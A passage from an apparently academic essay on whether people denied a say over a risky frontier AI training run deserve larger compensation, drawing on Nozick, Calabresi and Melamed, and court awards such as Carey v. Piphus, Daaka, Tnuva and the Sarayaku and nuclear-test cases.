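Premise 4 treats two kinds of control as one. Farid had a vote, but he had no control over his own exposure, and the run went ahead against his will. The same was true of Grace, except that she had no vote, and so lacked his equal share in a decision that they could only make together. If the base share compensated people for losing personal control, it would compensate Farid and Grace alike, and Grace could still object that she had no vote.

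A follower of Oberdiek might answer that the vote changes Farid's case more than this suggests. If the people at risk had the authority to decide together, then the company acted with their authority, including Farid's share of it, when it started the run. It did not take from him any decision that was his alone to make. In Grace's case, the company took that authority for itself. This seems the best defense of the objection, but it makes Grace's complaint larger than Farid's. It treats her as having suffered one larger wrong, where a defender of larger shares might see two.

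Grace's share doesn't depend on whether her exclusion counts as a separate wrong. The case for paying her more than Farid requires only that her complaint be stronger overall, and it can be stronger even if her exclusion only makes it worse to impose the risk on her. Similarly, a court could take account of an insult that made an assault worse without treating the insult as a second offence.

Whether Hugo has a claim over the cancelled run depends on whether being denied a say is a wrong in its own right. If a missing say only makes an imposed risk worse, he has no claim, because the company imposed no risk on him. If it is a wrong in its own right, he may have one, and so may everyone whom any abandoned project could have endangered. Companies consider many projects that they never carry out, and it would be strange if they owed the whole world money for each one. This is a reason to prefer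 the view that a missing say makes an imposed risk worse, at least as a basis for payment. Hugo could still demand a check on the company's power to schedule the next run.

Compensation also usually requires a harm, and *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* points out that many more actions would call for compensation if risks were themselves harms. If Maheshwari is right that a pure risk is not in itself a harm, Grace can have a stronger complaint than Farid without having suffered a greater harm. Someone who thinks compensation is only for harm would then give them the same amount.

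None of A, B, C and D is in Farid's position, because nobody held a vote on the real training runs. A has slight influence through elections but is still much closer to Grace's position than to Farid's. If Grace should receive something extra for having had no say, A should probably receive most of that amount too. The difference between A's share and B's would then be only a small part of the difference between Farid's and Grace's.

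## The price people could have asked for

Even if the company did not wrong B by leaving B out, B may have lost money as a result. If the company had needed B's permission, B could have asked for payment instead of taking whatever the company decided to give. This argument for a larger share does not depend on showing that B's exclusion was domination, usurpation or an insult.

Suppose B would need 10 units to make up for being exposed to the risk, and exposing B is worth 50 to the developer. Any price between 10 and 50 leaves both better off than no deal. The deal creates a gain of 50 − 10 = 40 units, so if they split the gain equally, the developer pays 10 + 20 = 30. If the developer goes ahead without asking and pays the base share of 10, B gets 20 less than under the equal split, and the developer keeps that 20.

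### Full and market compensation

By the definitions in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the 10 units are full compensation, because they leave B no worse off than if nobody had imposed the risk. The 30 units are market compensation, the price B and the developer would have negotiated beforehand. Nozick objects that full compensation gives the whole gain to one side. Letting people do anything to others as long as they pay full compensation has the same effect as requiring every sale to take place at the lowest price the seller would accept. He says nobody has given a reason why the buyer should always get the whole gain.

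Nozick thinks there is no acceptable theory of a fair price, and that the best way to find out what two people would agree on is to let them negotiate. The equal split that gives a price of 30 is therefore an assumption, not Nozick's claim, and a different split would change the result. If B were a poor negotiator and got only a quarter of the gain, the price would be 20 and B's loss 10.

A developer might answer that it buys chips, electricity and data but nothing from B, and that the danger to B is only a side effect. Nozick rejects this distinction in a footnote because places to dump side effects also have a market price. A factory, for example, can rent a farmer's field to pour waste on. But for aircraft noise, he asks airlines to pay only for soundproofing and any remaining loss in the value of nearby houses. This fully compensates the neighbours but gives them no share of the airlines'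 gain. Perhaps he asks for less here because an airport can't easily negotiate with every household under a flight path.

### Why not let people act first and pay later?

Fear is another of Nozick's reasons for not permitting every act whose victims are paid. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think that person was lucky. But if a stranger warns him that he may break the man's arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid. Even if attackers compensated the people they hurt, nobody would compensate everyone else who had been afraid. Not all acts cause this fear. Most people would not be afraid that a stranger might borrow their car and pay them in full for it.

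He adds that such a system uses people as means and lets others upset their plans arbitrarily. Some injuries can't be made up for with money, and whoever causes an injury may be unable to pay. These are serious objections to a dangerous training run, but they are mostly reasons to stop it. Only the point about dividing the gain gives B a reason to ask for 30 instead of 10.

Nozick also rejects the opposite rule, that nobody may ever affect others in these ways without asking first. Sometimes nobody knows in advance who the victim will be, or the victim is known but cannot be asked, having gone to a monastery for six months under a vow of silence. If an act has great benefits but asking first would cost more than they are worth, a ban would prevent those benefits. Nozick would therefore sometimes let people act first and compensate later, though he admits he has no precise rule for when. For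 risky acts, he thinks paying everyone exposed would be fairest but enormously cumbersome.

The cost of asking reduces what B could have gained. If the developer spends 10 units finding B, explaining the risk and negotiating, the gain from a deal falls from 40 to 30. An equal split then gives B 10 + 15 = 25. If asking costs 40 units or more, no gain is left to share.

### Property rules and liability rules

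Lawyers describe the same choice in terms from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants something has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take or destroy it without the holder's agreement if they pay a price that a court or another public body sets. A house usually has both kinds of protection. A private buyer needs the owner's consent, while a government that wants the land for a road can take it and pay.

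A third kind of rule forbids the sale altogether, as the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery. This kind of rule may be right for a risk of global catastrophe if the risk is too serious for anyone to accept, whether for themselves or for others. It would then make no sense to ask what B would have charged.

If a property rule protects B, B can refuse the risk and bargain for 30. Under a liability rule B can't refuse, but B's compensation need not be limited to 10. Calabresi and Melamed note that the official price may be an estimate of what the holder would have sold for. So a public body could set the price of exposure at 30 without giving anyone the power to stop the run. B would have a part in choosing that figure only if B had a say in that body.

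### A vote is worth much less than a veto

The 30-unit price depends on the developer needing B's permission. The all-affected principle usually gives B much less power than that. At most, B gets one vote among about eight billion, and the run can go ahead even if B votes against it.

B could sell such a vote for almost nothing. If everyone else were equally likely to vote either way, B's vote would settle the result about once in 110,000 times. Selling it would add less than 0.0001 units to B's expected loss, so B should accept almost any price. The developer also needs only about half the votes, so anyone who asks for 30 will lose the sale to someone who asks for 1.

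Nozick avoids this problem by starting from individual rights. He writes that others may not override a person's rights just because 51% of people agree. That makes each person's permission valuable, but this claim is much stronger than the all-affected principle, and most defenders of the principle would reject it.

Votes are worth more if the voters can bargain as a group. A world assembly could charge the developer 240 billion units for permission to go ahead with the run, or 30 for each person. A selfish majority might keep all of it, giving half the world about 60 each and the other half nothing, but someone who didn't know which half they would be in could still expect 30 on average. If B was entitled to a vote in an assembly like this, B did lose a chance at a good price.

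No such assembly exists, and the nearest substitutes are national governments. Suppose A's elected government could have stopped the run and made the developer pay A 30 for permission, but did not bother. A still had a chance to bargain through that government. B had no such chance, because B's government had no power to stop the run and so could not charge for permission. On these assumptions, B gets 30 under the argument and A gets 10, which is the kind of gap that defenders of larger shares are looking for.

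The assumptions overstate the power of A's government, because no law lets A's representatives sell permission for a run. A therefore had almost as little chance to bargain as B did. If A's government gained that power and used it well, A would collect 30 from the developer. Raising B to 30 would then close the gap between them and leave B with no more than A.

### If everyone could refuse

Giving everyone a veto creates a different problem. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. Each owner values their plot at $8,000, so the land is worth $8 million to its owners, and the park is worth $10 million to the town. Everyone could gain from a sale, but each owner can guess that the town would pay up to $2 million extra and ask for a large part of it. If enough of them hold out for more than $10,000, the total price exceeds $10 million and the sale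 fails.

Giving everyone in the world a veto would be far worse. With eight billion people and a gain of 40 units from each deal, the total gain is 320 billion units. Once everyone else has agreed to accept 10, the last person can demand nearly all of that gain. Two people who each insist on more than half of it would stop the run, and so would one person who refuses at any price.

If bargaining had broken down, the company would not have trained the model, and B would have faced no danger and received no payment. B is exactly as well off if the company trains the model anyway and pays B 10. B loses 20 only if everyone would have reached a deal that paid B 30. If the chance of such a deal was *q*, B's expected loss from not being asked is 20*q*. At a 10% chance, that is 2 units, and the chance is probably much lower when any of eight billion people could veto the deal.

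Nozick offers a possible limit on what hold-outs can charge. He describes a neighbour who plans an ugly building only so that the people next door will pay to have it cancelled. Nozick thinks this neighbour may charge at most for what they give up by cancelling, which is nothing, because they never wanted the building. Similarly, someone who does not mind the risk and refuses permission only to get money might have no claim to a share of the gain. B would rather avoid the danger, and so is more like a neighbour who wants the building, whom Nozick allows to bargain. But a developer would struggle to tell the two kinds of refusal apart, and the limit does not determine how much of the gain B should get.

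### What poor people would have accepted

Real bargains also depend on how much money people already have. Calabresi and Melamed point out that what people will pay for quiet, or for the right to make noise, can vary with their wealth. The payment they will accept for bearing a risk can vary with it too.

Suppose a banker in Zurich and a farm worker in Chad have no say over the run. If asked, the banker, who does not need the money, would refuse anything below 45. The worker, who has school fees due this week, would accept 11. If each receives a base share of 10, the banker has lost 35 by not being asked and the worker has lost 1. Compensating them for these losses would give nearly all the extra money to the banker.

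The girl in the Azerbaijani village would probably do badly too. It would be odd if a remedy meant to be fair to her paid her less than a banker for the same danger just because she was poor.

The natural reply is that the price should come from a fair bargain instead of a real one. If neither side could exploit the other's poverty or ignorance, the banker and the worker might both get 30. Setting payments this way is not unusual. Calabresi and Melamed observe that awards for accidents and for land the government takes have varied with society's views about distribution, and don't simply match the price the victims would have accepted.

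But accepting this reply means giving up the idea that B should get 20 extra because B lost 20. The worker would have accepted 11, so a payment of 30 is 19 more than the worker would have got by bargaining. The worker may well deserve 30, but the reason is now that the developer should share its gain fairly with the people it endangers.

That reason applies equally to people who had a say. Suppose the developer did ask the worker's neighbour, who was just as poor and agreed to 11. If only people who weren't asked receive the fair price of 30, the neighbour ends up 19 units worse off for having been asked. The obvious solution is to pay them both 30. But then A should also get 30, since A faces the same danger and never received a fair price for it. A defender of larger shares could insist that the neighbour is bound by the choice to accept 11, but that is harsh on someone who needed the money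 for school fees.

A fair price is therefore a better argument for a larger base share than for an addition that only some people receive.

### When English courts award a lost price

English courts sometimes award negotiating damages, which are based on what a person would have charged for permission that nobody sought. The UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018) is the leading case on when these damages are available for breach of contract.

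In 2006 Karen Morris-Garner sold her shares in a business she had co-founded, which supported young people leaving care, for £3.15 million. She and a colleague promised not to compete with it for three years, but their new company began competing in 2007, and they sold that company for £12.8 million in 2010. The trial judge allowed the old business to claim the fee it could reasonably have charged for releasing them from their promise. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the business had lost profits and goodwill, which are ordinary financial losses, and it should recover those losses as accurately as a court could measure them.

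The court's summary, *Morris-Garner and another (Appellants) v One Step (Support) Ltd (Respondent)* (2018), sets out when a lost price is and isn't the right measure.

| Situation | Can the claimant recover a lost price? |
|---|---|
| Someone uses another person's property without permission | Yes |
| Someone infringes a patent or similar right | Yes |
| A court could have ordered the defendant to stop, but awards money instead | Yes, as one way of setting the amount |
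| Someone breaks a contract that protected a valuable asset, such as a covenant over land | Yes |
| Someone breaks a contract and causes ordinary lost profits | No, only the actual loss |

A court can award the price only when the defendant has "taken something for nothing" and the claimant was entitled to charge for it. The court uses the imaginary negotiation only to value a right that the claimant already had.

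A recent dispute about daylight comes close to the 10–30–50 example. Gatehouse Chambers' *Rights to Light after Cooper v Ludgate House Ltd* (2025) reports that two London leaseholders complained that a new 19-storey office building had darkened their flats, and asked the High Court to order the demolition of large parts of it. The judge refused, but awarded them £500,000 and £350,000. According to Macfarlanes' *Cooper v Ludgate House Ltd*, these sums were a share of the extra value that the developer gained by acquiring their rights of light. New Law Journal's *Light dispute sheds clarity on nuisance* reports that the judge rejected a ransom price and preferred a realistic valuation based on evidence.

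The price a court considers reasonable can be far below an equal split. In the 1974 case that began this line of awards, a developer built houses in breach of a covenant, and the judge set the fee at 5% of the developer's profit. If B received 5% of the 40-unit gain, the price would be 12, and B would have lost 2 by not being asked.

These cases are an incomplete analogy for B, mainly because the leaseholders had a legal right to their light before the building went up, whereas B has no recognised right to stop a training run in another country. A court therefore has nothing to value. If courts or a treaty gave B such a right, and a judge then let a run go ahead because its benefits were so great, B would have a good claim to a share of those benefits.

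Large groups of people whom nobody consulted have also struggled to win a standard payment. Richard Lloyd sued Google for secretly tracking some 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales, and suggested £750 for each of them, or about £3 billion. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021). The data protection law then in force compensated people for financial loss or distress, but not for the unlawful use of their data alone. Lloyd would also have had to show what Google did with each person's data. The ruling depended on the wording of one statute, but B's claim would face a similar obstacle wherever the law requires proof of a loss to each person.

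### If every risk had a price

The missing right could be a right not to have risks imposed on you. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines a well-known difficulty with this proposal: if every stranger a woman endangers by driving to work could refuse the risk, she could never make the trip.

Holm considers two solutions. One is that a risk violates the right only above some threshold. The other is that people may infringe the right as long as they compensate everyone affected. Holm argues that both have serious practical problems, and that the difficulty seems fatal to the right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

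If people may infringe the right and pay, the woman can drive to work, but she owes hundreds of tiny payments every day. To pay full compensation, she needs to know only how much danger she caused. Market compensation is harder because she has to pay a share of her gain, so she also needs to know how much each trip was worth to her.

Many of these debts might cancel out. Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks because each gains the same freedom in return. Two drivers who endanger each other equally would then owe each other nothing. The training run endangers B, but B does not endanger the developer in return, so B's claim would remain. This is a sensible reason to treat frontier AI differently from driving. But many small risks are also one-sided, such as those a delivery company imposes on people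 who never drive, so the right still needs a threshold to deal with them.

Any threshold will also be awkward to apply to AI. Suppose developers need permission only for runs that cost each person at least 2 units. A single run with a 1% risk costs 10 units, so it needs permission. But if developers spread the same risk over ten runs, each costs B only 1 unit, and none of them needs permission. Regulators could apply the threshold to each company's total for the year, but ten companies could then carry out one run each. A limit on all companies' combined risk would work better, but someone would have to decide which companies could use it.

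## What courts and public inquiries have awarded

Judges have often had to decide whether people denied a say in a decision are owed money for that alone, on top of compensation for any injury. The question arises when a school suspends a pupil without a hearing, a surgeon operates without explaining the danger, or a government lets an oil company onto a community's land without consulting its residents. Awards for being left out have ranged from nothing to a few thousand dollars a person.

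### A dollar for a missing hearing

In January 1974 the principal of a Chicago high school saw Jarius Piphus, a first-year pupil, sharing what looked like a marijuana cigarette, and had him suspended for 20 days. Officials met his family a few days later, but only to explain the suspension, not to find out whether he had been smoking. Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader, also got 20 days, for refusing to take off an earring that his principal considered a gang sign and he considered a symbol of black pride. Piphus sued for $3,000 and Brisco for $5,000.

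In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what damages two boys could recover after school officials violated their right to a fair procedure by suspending them without a proper hearing. If a hearing would have prevented the suspensions, the boys could claim damages for them. If the schools would have suspended them anyway, they could recover no more than one dollar, unless they proved some other injury. The court reasoned that rights protect particular interests, and that damages should match the injury to those interests. A hearing protects pupils from mistaken punishment, so a pupil who deserved the punishment has not suffered the injury that a hearing is meant to prevent.

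The boys argued that they should not have to prove distress, because punishment without a hearing always causes it. The court disagreed, reasoning that some people don't mind a faulty procedure and others learn of the fault only when they see a lawyer. A pupil's distress may also come from the suspension rather than the missing hearing. Pupils could therefore claim for distress only if they proved that the lack of a hearing had caused it.

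This rule would do little for B. If consulting people like B would have made the training run safer, B could claim for the extra risk, but the base share already covers that risk. If consultation would have changed nothing, B would get a dollar.

In 2011 the UK Supreme Court awarded a similar token sum, £1, to Walumba Lumba, a foreign prisoner whom the government had detained under a secret policy. The award was so small because officials could and would have detained him lawfully under the published policy. But *Vindicatory Damages*, a judge's speech from the Federal Court of Australia, names several leading scholars who think courts should award substantial sums to vindicate a right, even when its violation caused no further loss.

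### What a lost vote is worth

Courts have sometimes treated votes differently from hearings. Around 1700, a constable in Aylesbury, England, stopped Matthew Ashby from voting in a parliamentary election, although Ashby was entitled to vote. A jury awarded Ashby £5, and the House of Lords upheld the award in 1703, even though the candidates he favoured had won without his vote. In a footnote to its ruling on the Chicago pupils, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that Ashby's case appears to support substantial damages for the loss of a vote alone, and called it quite relevant to American voting cases.

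The same court read awards like Ashby's more narrowly in 1986, in *Memphis Community School District v. Stachura*. It treated them as compensation for the real but hard-to-measure injury of being unable to vote in a particular election. Juries may estimate that injury, but they may not award damages for the importance of the right in the abstract.

Ashby's case is probably the best precedent for paying B more than A. His vote would not have changed who won, so the £5 he was awarded cannot have been compensation for a worse result. But the constable broke the law by refusing a vote that Ashby already had a legal right to cast, and no law gives B a vote on a training run.

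Three centuries later, the European Court of Human Rights awarded a prisoner no damages for the same loss, being denied a vote. John Hirst was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, and British law barred convicted prisoners from voting. In *Case of Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), the judges held by twelve votes to five that the ban violated the right to free elections, because it covered nearly all convicted prisoners whatever their crime or sentence. Hirst asked for £5,000 for suffering and distress. The British government argued that winning the case was compensation enough, and that any award should be at most £1,000.

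The court ordered Britain to pay €23,200 towards Hirst's costs and expenses but awarded him no damages. It reasoned that Britain would now have to take steps to secure the right to vote, and that this could count as satisfaction for him. That is a good reason to prefer reform to money for future elections, but it does not explain why he should get nothing for the elections he had already missed, which no reform could give back.

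Reform was also slow. When ten inmates of Scottish jails later won the same finding, the court refused them damages and costs, according to the Law Gazette. 11KBW's *Christopher Knight in Significant ECtHR Prisoner Voting Judgment* reports that the same section of the law still kept a prisoner from voting in the 2019 general election. A declaration that B should have had a say might have as little effect on a government that did not want to act.

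The European court does sometimes award damages for a lost vote. In 2010 it awarded €3,000 to Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian man who had lost his vote because he was under partial guardianship for a psychiatric condition. That was about half of what Hirst had asked for.

### Two patients who did not give informed consent

William Ewan died in 2007, at 86, after surgeons in Leicester used a fairly new procedure to treat a faulty heart valve. The hospital trust admitted that it had not properly explained the risks, and that he would have refused the operation if it had. The High Court awarded his estate £15,592, including £5,500 for pain and suffering, according to *Case of note*, a summary by NHS Resolution, which handles claims against English hospitals. His daughter asked the Court of Appeal for a further £50,000 for the invasion of his autonomy.

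The court refused in *Shaw v Kovac*. Deka Chambers' *Can a failure to obtain informed consent* (2017), an article by barristers, quotes the main reasons, which Lord Justice Davis gave:

- Patients' right to choose is the reason doctors have to explain risks in the first place, so ordinary damages for breaking that duty already reflect it.
- A separate award would be due even if the operation was a complete success, or if the patient would have agreed to it anyway.
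- Most legal wrongs involve some loss of autonomy, so it would be hard to confine the award to patients.

Davis also refused to award a smaller, standard sum. English courts had once awarded such a sum, £15,000, to a woman who had a child after a botched sterilisation, but Davis thought that case exceptional. He accepted that patients can receive more if knowing that nobody asked them makes their suffering worse.

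Davis's first reason resembles the objection that the base share already compensates people for lacking a say, but that reason is more convincing for Ewan than for B. The hospital owed Ewan's estate damages only because it had not obtained his informed consent, so the £15,592 already accounted for the missing consent. B's base share is the same with or without B's consent.

Israel's Supreme Court took the opposite view of lost autonomy in *Miassa Ali Daaka v. Carmel Hospital, Haifa* (1999). Daaka went into hospital in 1988 for an operation on her left leg. Staff asked her to sign a consent form for a biopsy of her right shoulder when she was already sedated on the operating table. The biopsy found no cancer, but it left the shoulder stiff, and she had a 35% disability.

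The doctors had not been negligent in deciding on the biopsy or carrying it out. The judges disagreed about what Daaka would have said if someone had asked her properly:

| Opinion | Would she have agreed? | What she should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Or, with the majority | Almost certainly | Nothing for the shoulder, but a sum for lost autonomy |
| Justice Strasberg-Cohen | A 50% chance | Half the damages for the shoulder, plus a sum for lost autonomy |
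| Justice Beinisch, dissenting | No | Full damages for the shoulder, and nothing separate for autonomy |

Justice Or's opinion prevailed, and Daaka received 15,000 shekels, about $3,500 at the time. Justice Or reasoned that running one's own life is part of one's welfare, so taking a decision away from someone is a kind of damage, even if they would have made the same decision. He said the payment should be more than symbolic but restrained, and larger if the doctor disclosed less or if the undisclosed danger was more serious or more likely. He was not worried about a flood of claims, because earlier warnings of one had not come true.

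Daaka's case is the clearest judicial support for step 4, since she got money for not being asked and nothing for her injury. Justice Or's way of setting the amount also suits AI better than a flat dollar does, because an undisclosed 1% chance of catastrophe would count as very serious and a stranger's frisbee would count for almost nothing.

But Daaka could have stopped the biopsy by refusing it, so on the scale of influence used earlier, she lost a veto. B lost at most one voice among billions, and Or's reasoning about control of one's own body provides no basis for valuing that loss.

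### Silicone in the milk

Israeli courts later extended the ruling in Daaka's case to a large group. For about seven months in 1995, Tnuva, the country's biggest food company, added silicone to its low-fat long-life milk to stop it frothing, and sold about 13 million litres. It did not list the silicone on the carton, and the milk violated a binding official standard.

The trial court estimated that 220,000 people had drunk the milk and set their loss at 250 shekels each, for a total of 55 million shekels. *Tnuva fined NIS 55 million for silicone in milk scandal* (Lifshitz) gives the total as about $15.55 million, which is about $71 per person.

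On appeal, in *Tnuva Central Cooperative v. Raabi Estate* (2011), the Supreme Court of Israel kept the figure of 250 shekels per person but reduced the number of people counted. Evidence from the consumers' side suggested that 30% of them did not care about the silicone. The court held that lost autonomy calls for compensation only when it causes feelings such as anger or frustration, so it excluded that 30%. That left 154,000 people, for a total of 38.5 million shekels.

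Nobody could identify the milk drinkers, so none of them received 250 shekels. The court divided the money Tnuva had to pay between research grants and free dairy products for people in need. The people Tnuva had misled gained nothing unless they happened to benefit from one of these schemes.

Israeli law has since become stricter. A class-action ruling, Afik & Co.'s *Class Action (Tel Aviv) 11278-10-19 Yehoshua Klein v. Oil Refineries Ltd* (2026), describes the prevailing approach. Under this approach, courts should not compensate someone who has lost only the power to choose, outside the "hard core" of autonomy, and has only weak feelings about the loss.

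Requiring anger works badly for AI risk. The girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing, because she can't be angry about a decision she has never heard of. A company would also owe less if fewer people found out what it had done, which rewards secrecy. The test makes more sense for milk, where someone who learns about the silicone and doesn't mind has probably lost little.

### Oil exploration in Sarayaku

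The Sarayaku are an Indigenous people of about 1,200 in the Ecuadorian Amazon. From the late 1990s Ecuador allowed a private oil company to explore on their land. The International Centre on Human Rights and Drug Policy's *Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012) lists felled forest, ruined caves and polluted drinking water among the results. The company also left explosives in the ground.

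In *Case of the Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had violated the community's rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity. Ecuador had left the oil company to seek an understanding with the Sarayaku. The company negotiated directly with some members and ignored the community's own political organisation, and a contractor prepared the environmental plan without the community's involvement. In 2003 officials announced that the work would go ahead with or without the community's agreement. The court held that none of this amounted to consultation, which requires genuine dialogue aimed at reaching agreement.

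By that standard, an AI company's survey of the public would not count as consultation, and a government could not rely on one to meet its own duty to consult. That duty is harder to extend to B because it rests on treaties that protect Indigenous peoples and on the community's ownership of the land, and B has neither.

According to ESCR-Net's *Pueblo Indígena Kichwa de Sarayaku vs. Ecuador*, the court ordered Ecuador to pay $90,000 for material damage and $1.25 million for non-material damage. The $1.25 million comes to about $1,040 per community member. Ecuador also had to remove the explosives, consult the Sarayaku before any future project, train its officials in Indigenous rights and acknowledge its responsibility in public on Sarayaku land.

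The $1.25 million compensated the Sarayaku for much more than not being consulted. The database of CEJIL, a human rights organisation, lists the grounds as the people's suffering, the harm to their cultural identity and territory, and the changes to their way of life. Most of these would have been reasons for compensation even if Ecuador had consulted the Sarayaku and then ignored their answer.

### Radiation experiments without consent

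Governments have also had to decide what to pay large numbers of people they exposed to radiation. In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate research the US government had sponsored since 1944. Its *Final Report* (1995) distinguished people the experiments had harmed from people researchers had wronged but not harmed.

The committee recommended money and an apology for people physically injured in experiments that offered them no medical benefit. It recommended a personal apology, but no money, for people who had taken part in such experiments without proper consent but were not physically harmed.

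The committee made an exception for cases in which officials had hidden an experiment to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, which kept the subjects from pursuing a complaint. It recommended an apology and compensation for these people or their families, even if the subjects had no physical injury. The best-known subjects were 18 hospital patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of twelve people injected with plutonium or uranium, or about $400,000 for each person injected.

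People who were wronged but not harmed have sometimes received money. In the 1940s and 1950s, researchers fed breakfast cereal containing radioactive tracers to boys at the Fernald School, a Massachusetts institution for children classed as mentally disabled. They had recruited some of the boys into a "science club" without telling them about the radiation. A state task force later found no significant effects on the boys' health, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Quaker Oats settled a lawsuit by former pupils for $1.85 million. The defendants may have paid to end the bad publicity, so the settlement doesn't establish that they owed the money.

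The committee's exception would matter for AI if a developer concealed how dangerous it thought a training run was. B would then have a stronger claim to money than if the developer had published its estimate and gone ahead without asking. But A would have the same claim, because concealment would also stop A from using what little influence A has.

### Nuclear tests in Nevada and the Marshall Islands

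American nuclear testing is closer to the comparison between A and B than any court case is. Between 1951 and 1962, fallout from tests in Nevada drifted over Utah, whose residents could vote in American elections. Between 1946 and 1958, the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it administered for most of that time on behalf of the United Nations. The Marshallese, who could not vote in American elections, petitioned the UN in 1954 to stop the tests, but they continued for another four years.

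The residents of Utah had less of a say than their votes suggest, because officials assured them that the fallout was not dangerous. The people of Bikini Atoll were asked for their consent, but only after the navy had announced that it would hold the tests there. In February 1946 an American officer asked all 167 of them whether they would leave their homes for the good of mankind, and their leader agreed.

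Congress began paying Americans who had lived downwind of nuclear tests under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. In the act, Congress acknowledged that the government had "involuntarily subjected" them to an increased risk, and apologised. But the act pays only people who develop a disease on a fixed list, mostly cancers, so those who faced the same danger and stayed healthy receive no money. Claimants must show that they lived in a covered area during a covered period, but they do not have to prove that fallout caused their disease.

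The payments are flat within each category. People downwind used to receive $50,000. The programme lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived it in 2025 and raised the sum to $100,000. The new law also covers people in New Mexico who lived downwind of the first nuclear test, in 1945. People who became ill after living near nuclear waste in parts of four other states can claim $50,000, or their medical costs if those are higher.

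In the Marshall Islands, the United States provided $150 million in 1986 as a final settlement, and a special tribunal decided individual claims. The tribunal also used a list of diseases, but it scaled its awards to the diagnosis, up to $125,000. In 2001 it awarded the people of Bikini about $563 million for their land and their exile:

| Ground | Award |
|---|---|
| Lost use of the atoll | $278 million |
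| Cleaning it up | $251.5 million |
| Hardship after the move | $33.8 million |

None of these schemes paid anyone extra for having no political voice. For the worst cancers, a Marshallese claimant's award was at one time more than twice what a Utah resident could get, but the amount depended on the diagnosis, not on whether the claimant could vote. The hardship award for Bikini compensated people for what they went through in exile, including hunger, but not for the navy having made the decision before asking them.

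What people collected did differ with their political voice. American claimants received their payments in full. The tribunal's fund had only about $2.3 million for the people of Bikini, less than half of 1% of their award, and American courts dismissed their attempt to recover the rest. People downwind in the United States had senators who could press for better terms, and a 2025 law provided them. That law left out Guam, whose residents had campaigned to be included but have only a non-voting delegate in Congress. Cost and the strength of the medical evidence also affect what Congress will pay for, so political voice is surely not the whole explanation. Still, B would be unwise to rely on an award that only A's representatives could fund.

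### Which wrongs drew money

The table shows what each claimant or group received for the missing say alone, leaving out payments for injuries, land and legal costs.

| Who was left out | What they lacked | Payment for that alone | How it was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago pupils | A hearing | At most $1 | Flat |
| Matthew Ashby | A vote | £5 | By a jury |
| John Hirst | A vote | Nothing, only a declaration | – |
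| Alajos Kiss | A vote | €3,000 | For the individual |
| William Ewan | Informed consent | Nothing | – |
| Miassa Daaka | Informed consent | 15,000 shekels | Scaled to the gravity of the case |
| Tnuva's customers | A choice about what they drank | 250 shekels each, spent on public purposes | Flat |
| The Sarayaku | Consultation | An unknown part of $1.25 million | One sum for the community |
| Uninjured radiation subjects | Consent | An apology, with money only if officials hid the experiment | – |
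| People near nuclear tests | A say over the tests | Nothing | – |

Compensation for being denied a say seems easiest to win when the decision belonged to the person left out. Daaka had the right to decide what happened to her shoulder, and Tnuva's customers had the right to decide what they drank. The Sarayaku did not clearly have a veto, but the land was theirs. B's claim concerns a decision that B could at most have shared with billions of other people, so it is closer to the cases about votes, in which claimants received £5, €3,000 and nothing.

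The sums also depend on what a court can find out. Judges could examine Daaka's operation and adjust her award to it. They could not examine the circumstances of 154,000 unknown milk drinkers, so they settled on a standard figure. A flat sum is therefore not good evidence that everyone suffered the same wrong.

A bigger problem with the argument for larger shares is that most of these rulings compare a person's position with what it would have been if someone had asked them, rather than with the position of people who had a say. In Carey, a pupil denied a hearing was owed a dollar however other pupils were treated. The rulings support a gap between what B and A are owed only if we assume that A had an adequate say in the training run, but A had little influence over it.

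### From one patient to eight billion people

Even small awards become enormous if nearly everyone in the world receives one.

| Rate | Per person | For eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago pupils | $1 | $8 billion |
| Tnuva's customers | $71 | About $570 billion |
| The Sarayaku, counting the whole non-material award | $1,040 | About $8.3 trillion |
| Daaka | $3,500 | $28 trillion |

Leaving out American voters, who are about 3% of humanity, would barely change the totals. At Daaka's rate, the total is roughly a quarter of annual world output. Even at the Tnuva rate, it is more than the $488 billion that a company earning $5 trillion would give away in the Windfall Clause example. A token dollar per person would still be a serious penalty for most companies, although it would mean little to the people who received it.

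Even at a much larger scale, a fund for people without a say in AI development could pay flat sums by category, as the nuclear-test programme does, without requiring each person to sue. Eligible people would also be easier to identify than in the Tnuva case, where nobody kept a list of who drank the milk. Almost everyone alive was exposed to the training run, and nationality and age are usually easy to check.

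The legal basis carries over less well to AI. Every successful claimant here relied on an existing right, such as a vote in a particular election or control over their own body. A court that recognised a new right to be consulted about distant risks would have to explain why that right did not also cover power stations, bank rescues and wars. Davis's worry about where to stop seems excessive for hospital patients, a limited group with a clear right to refuse, but it is much harder to dismiss for a new right that everyone would hold.

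The Marshall Islands tribunal based its awards on what people had lost, but the settlement had fixed the fund years earlier, and the awards eventually came to more than ten times the fund. A scheme that promised B a set number of dollars for lacking a say could also owe more than it had if AI's gains turned out smaller than expected. Defining the addition as a fraction of the gains would avoid that shortfall, but B's payment would then depend on how much money AI made as well as on how badly the company had treated B.

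## Children, people under autocracy and other contested groups

A fund that paid flat sums by category would first have to choose the categories. B, C and D all lack a say over the training run, but for different reasons. B never belonged to the country that could regulate the run. C's rulers hold no competitive elections. D is nine, and hardly anyone thinks nine-year-olds should vote. These reasons affect whether anyone is to blame for their lack of a say, and if so, who should pay for it.

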